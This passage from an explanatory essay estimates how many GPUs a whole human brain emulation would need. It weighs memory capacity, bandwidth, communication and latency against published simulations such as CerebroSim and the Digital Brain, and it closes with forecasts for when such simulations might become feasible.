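Five-compartment neurons make bandwidth the limit even with event-driven synapses. Each neuron has 20 variables, and reading and writing them all moves 160 bytes per step. The program could avoid most of this traffic by loading a neuron once and computing several steps before moving to the next, as Cremonesi and Schürmann assumed for their processor. If every spike took at least one millisecond to arrive, the program could compute ten steps at a time, and the bandwidth requirement would fall from 43,000 GPUs to about 6,300.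 Storage would then be the limit again.

The essay estimates that an event-driven emulation would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with memory capacity as the limit. This emulation can learn, unlike the models in the table, and learning doubles the data per synapse to 32 bytes. Shortening some of the numbers to 16 bits reduces the total from about 5 petabytes to 3.5, which would fill roughly 40,000 GPUs. The central estimate of 20,000 depends on also deleting the weakest synapses, which, according to the essay, nobody has tested in a realistic brain simulation.

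It probably also underestimates bandwidth needs. It assumes 64 bytes per synaptic event and says that scattered access might achieve only 10 to 30% of full bandwidth. At those rates, handling 170 trillion events per second would take about 11,000 to 32,000 H100s, before counting any neuron updates. At 10%, bandwidth would be a tighter limit than memory capacity in the central estimate.

### Communication between the machines

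Spreading a brain simulation over 10,000 GPUs puts 8.6 million neurons on each, and together those neurons fire 8.6 million times per second. If a spike takes up four bytes, sending every spike from one GPU to one other takes 34 megabytes per second. A GPU therefore sends 0.7 gigabytes per second if each spike has to reach 20 other GPUs on average, and 17 gigabytes per second if it has to reach 500.

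The number of destinations depends on the wiring and on how the program divides the neurons among GPUs. About half of a neuron's connections are local and could stay on one GPU. Nearly every one of the other 580 or so would need its own message if their targets were scattered at random over the brain, but one message could serve many synapses if the targets were concentrated in a few areas.

The network links used by the Digital Brain, the GPU simulation by Lu and colleagues, can carry 25 gigabytes per second, which is enough in theory for either case. But the program achieved only 0.8 to 1.4 gigabytes per second. At those rates, if each spike had 500 destinations, communication would limit the simulation's speed and make it run more than ten times slower than real time. Each node of LineShine, the machine that ran CerebroSim, has links with a combined capacity of 200 gigabytes per second,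 but the program would have to combine short messages to use that capacity well.

Latency is an exception to the rule. Adding machines doesn't make messages arrive sooner, so latency limits how fast the simulation can run. In a real-time simulation with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the GPUs have 100 microseconds to compute each step and exchange any spikes that are due in the next one. A message takes about one microsecond to cross a single link in LineShine's network, so real-time simulation is possible in principle.

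The essay suggests that an emulation on 20,000 H100s could run at up to five times real time. Each GPU would hold 4.3 million five-compartment neurons, and the arithmetic for one step would take 11 microseconds. But this estimate leaves out memory traffic. Even with 16-bit numbers, the neurons' variables take up 172 megabytes per GPU, much more than fits in the H100's shared cache. Reading and writing them all takes about 103 microseconds at full bandwidth. Unless the program could compute several steps at a time, the neuron updates alone would make the emulation slightly slower than real time.

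### Checking the rule against actual machines

Feng and colleagues' CerebroSim has as many neurons and synapses as the point-neuron model above. It runs on LineShine, where each node has 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of slower memory. Storing 8 bytes per synapse in the fast memory would take 12,500 nodes, and the largest run used 18,432. The simulation needs at least 4,608 nodes, which have 2.7 petabytes of fast and slow memory combined. That is about 27 bytes per synapse, close to NEST's figure.

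The bandwidth estimate can be tested against the Digital Brain but not against CerebroSim, because Feng and colleagues do not say how much brain activity they simulated. At its lowest firing rate, the Digital Brain's 47.8 trillion synapses handled about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ events per second of simulated time. At 72 bytes per event, delivering them in real time would take the full bandwidth of about 24,000 of its GPUs. It had 14,012, so bandwidth for spike delivery would explain running 1.7 times slower than real time, but the measured slowdown was a factor of 65.

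Neuron updates would add something to the 1.7, but far too little to close the gap. By this measure, the program ran at only about 3% of the speed its memory would allow. Schons attributes the slowdown mainly to the links between GPUs, and Lu and colleagues also found that many GPUs were waiting for slower ones. If a program on H100s reached the same 3%, a real-time simulation of the point-neuron brain would take about 240,000 of them instead of 10,000. The percentage a program can reach is therefore one of the most important numbers in the estimate, and nobody has measured it for a human-sized network on current GPUs.

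Memory capacity is less of an obstacle for the largest supercomputers. The American machine El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, which is almost seven times what the synapses of the point-neuron model need. But capacity has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Compared with Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004, El Capitan has about 42,000 times the arithmetic speed and 540 times the memory.

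### What regularity can change

Regular wiring can reduce storage. If a program can regenerate synapses from a seed, it no longer needs 10,000 GPUs to hold them. But a real-time simulation would still need about 7,000 GPUs to provide enough bandwidth, so the saving is only 30%. Regeneration helps much more when researchers are willing to run the model slowly on a small machine.

Storing the targets of a spike next to each other in memory would reduce the traffic per event from 72 bytes to 16, so spike delivery would need the bandwidth of about 480 GPUs instead of 2,150. Longer minimum delays would let the program compute several steps each time it loads a neuron. Running many identical copies would reduce the storage needed per copy.

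The main benefit of regularity in artificial networks is more efficient arithmetic, which would make almost no difference to the number of GPUs a brain simulation needs. The point-neuron model needs 10,000 GPUs for storage and only 80 for arithmetic, so it would still need 10,000 even if its arithmetic were 100 times as efficient.

Some demands remain however well the programmer arranges the work. The machines have to store the weights a brain has learned. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ weights would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s, even if the wiring took up no space. The program also has to simulate every spike, because leaving some out would change the model. Each step depends on the one before, so the machines must keep exchanging messages.

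### Could one GPU be enough?

Some writers hold that one or a few GPUs can already match a brain's arithmetic. The earlier estimate for a brain-sized artificial network is an example, though by that estimate one GPU also has far too little memory. This is consistent with the budget above, in which the synaptic events need the arithmetic of 1.5 GPUs and the storage of 10,000.

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes went further, estimating a chance of about 75% that one high-end gaming computer could run an AI with human abilities at human speed, given the right algorithm. His estimate was for what Carlsmith calls a task-functional model, which does not have to store every synapse and so could need less memory than a brain simulation. But the claim depends on an algorithm that needs far less memory than the brain's synapses seem to hold, and the amount of arithmetic the brain does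 is not evidence that such an algorithm exists.

At the other extreme, Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher, estimated in 2015 that a brain does about 10²¹ FLOP/s, largely because he counted a lot of computation inside the dendrites. About 15 million H100s could do that much on their ordinary units. The first surrogate network for a detailed neuron led to a similar total, but the much smaller surrogates that followed make such high estimates less convincing.

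### When will whole-brain simulations be feasible?

*Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* (Igarashi, 2025) estimates that simulating a whole mouse brain at the level of cells could become feasible around 2034 and a marmoset brain around 2044. A human brain would probably take longer. The estimates are extrapolated from trends in supercomputers and in classifying cell types, mapping connections and recording brain activity.

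Igarashi published these dates after Lu and colleagues had simulated 86 billion neurons, so he evidently expects more of a human brain simulation than the right number of neurons. He wrote that nobody had yet simulated the whole human brain, and gave insufficient computing and a lack of measurements as reasons. Arkhipov, who helped build the detailed mouse cortex model, was more optimistic about the hardware. He told GeekWire that very detailed simulations of larger brains "may be possible sooner than previously expected", but he was speaking only of technical feasibility.

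Schons expects the first human brain emulation by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He thinks collecting the data to set each neuron's parameters is a bigger problem than running the model. Fitting the parameters also takes computing, possibly a great deal, because it may require running the model many times. Zanichelli and colleagues left the computing for fitting out of their estimates because it varies so much with the model, the data and the method.
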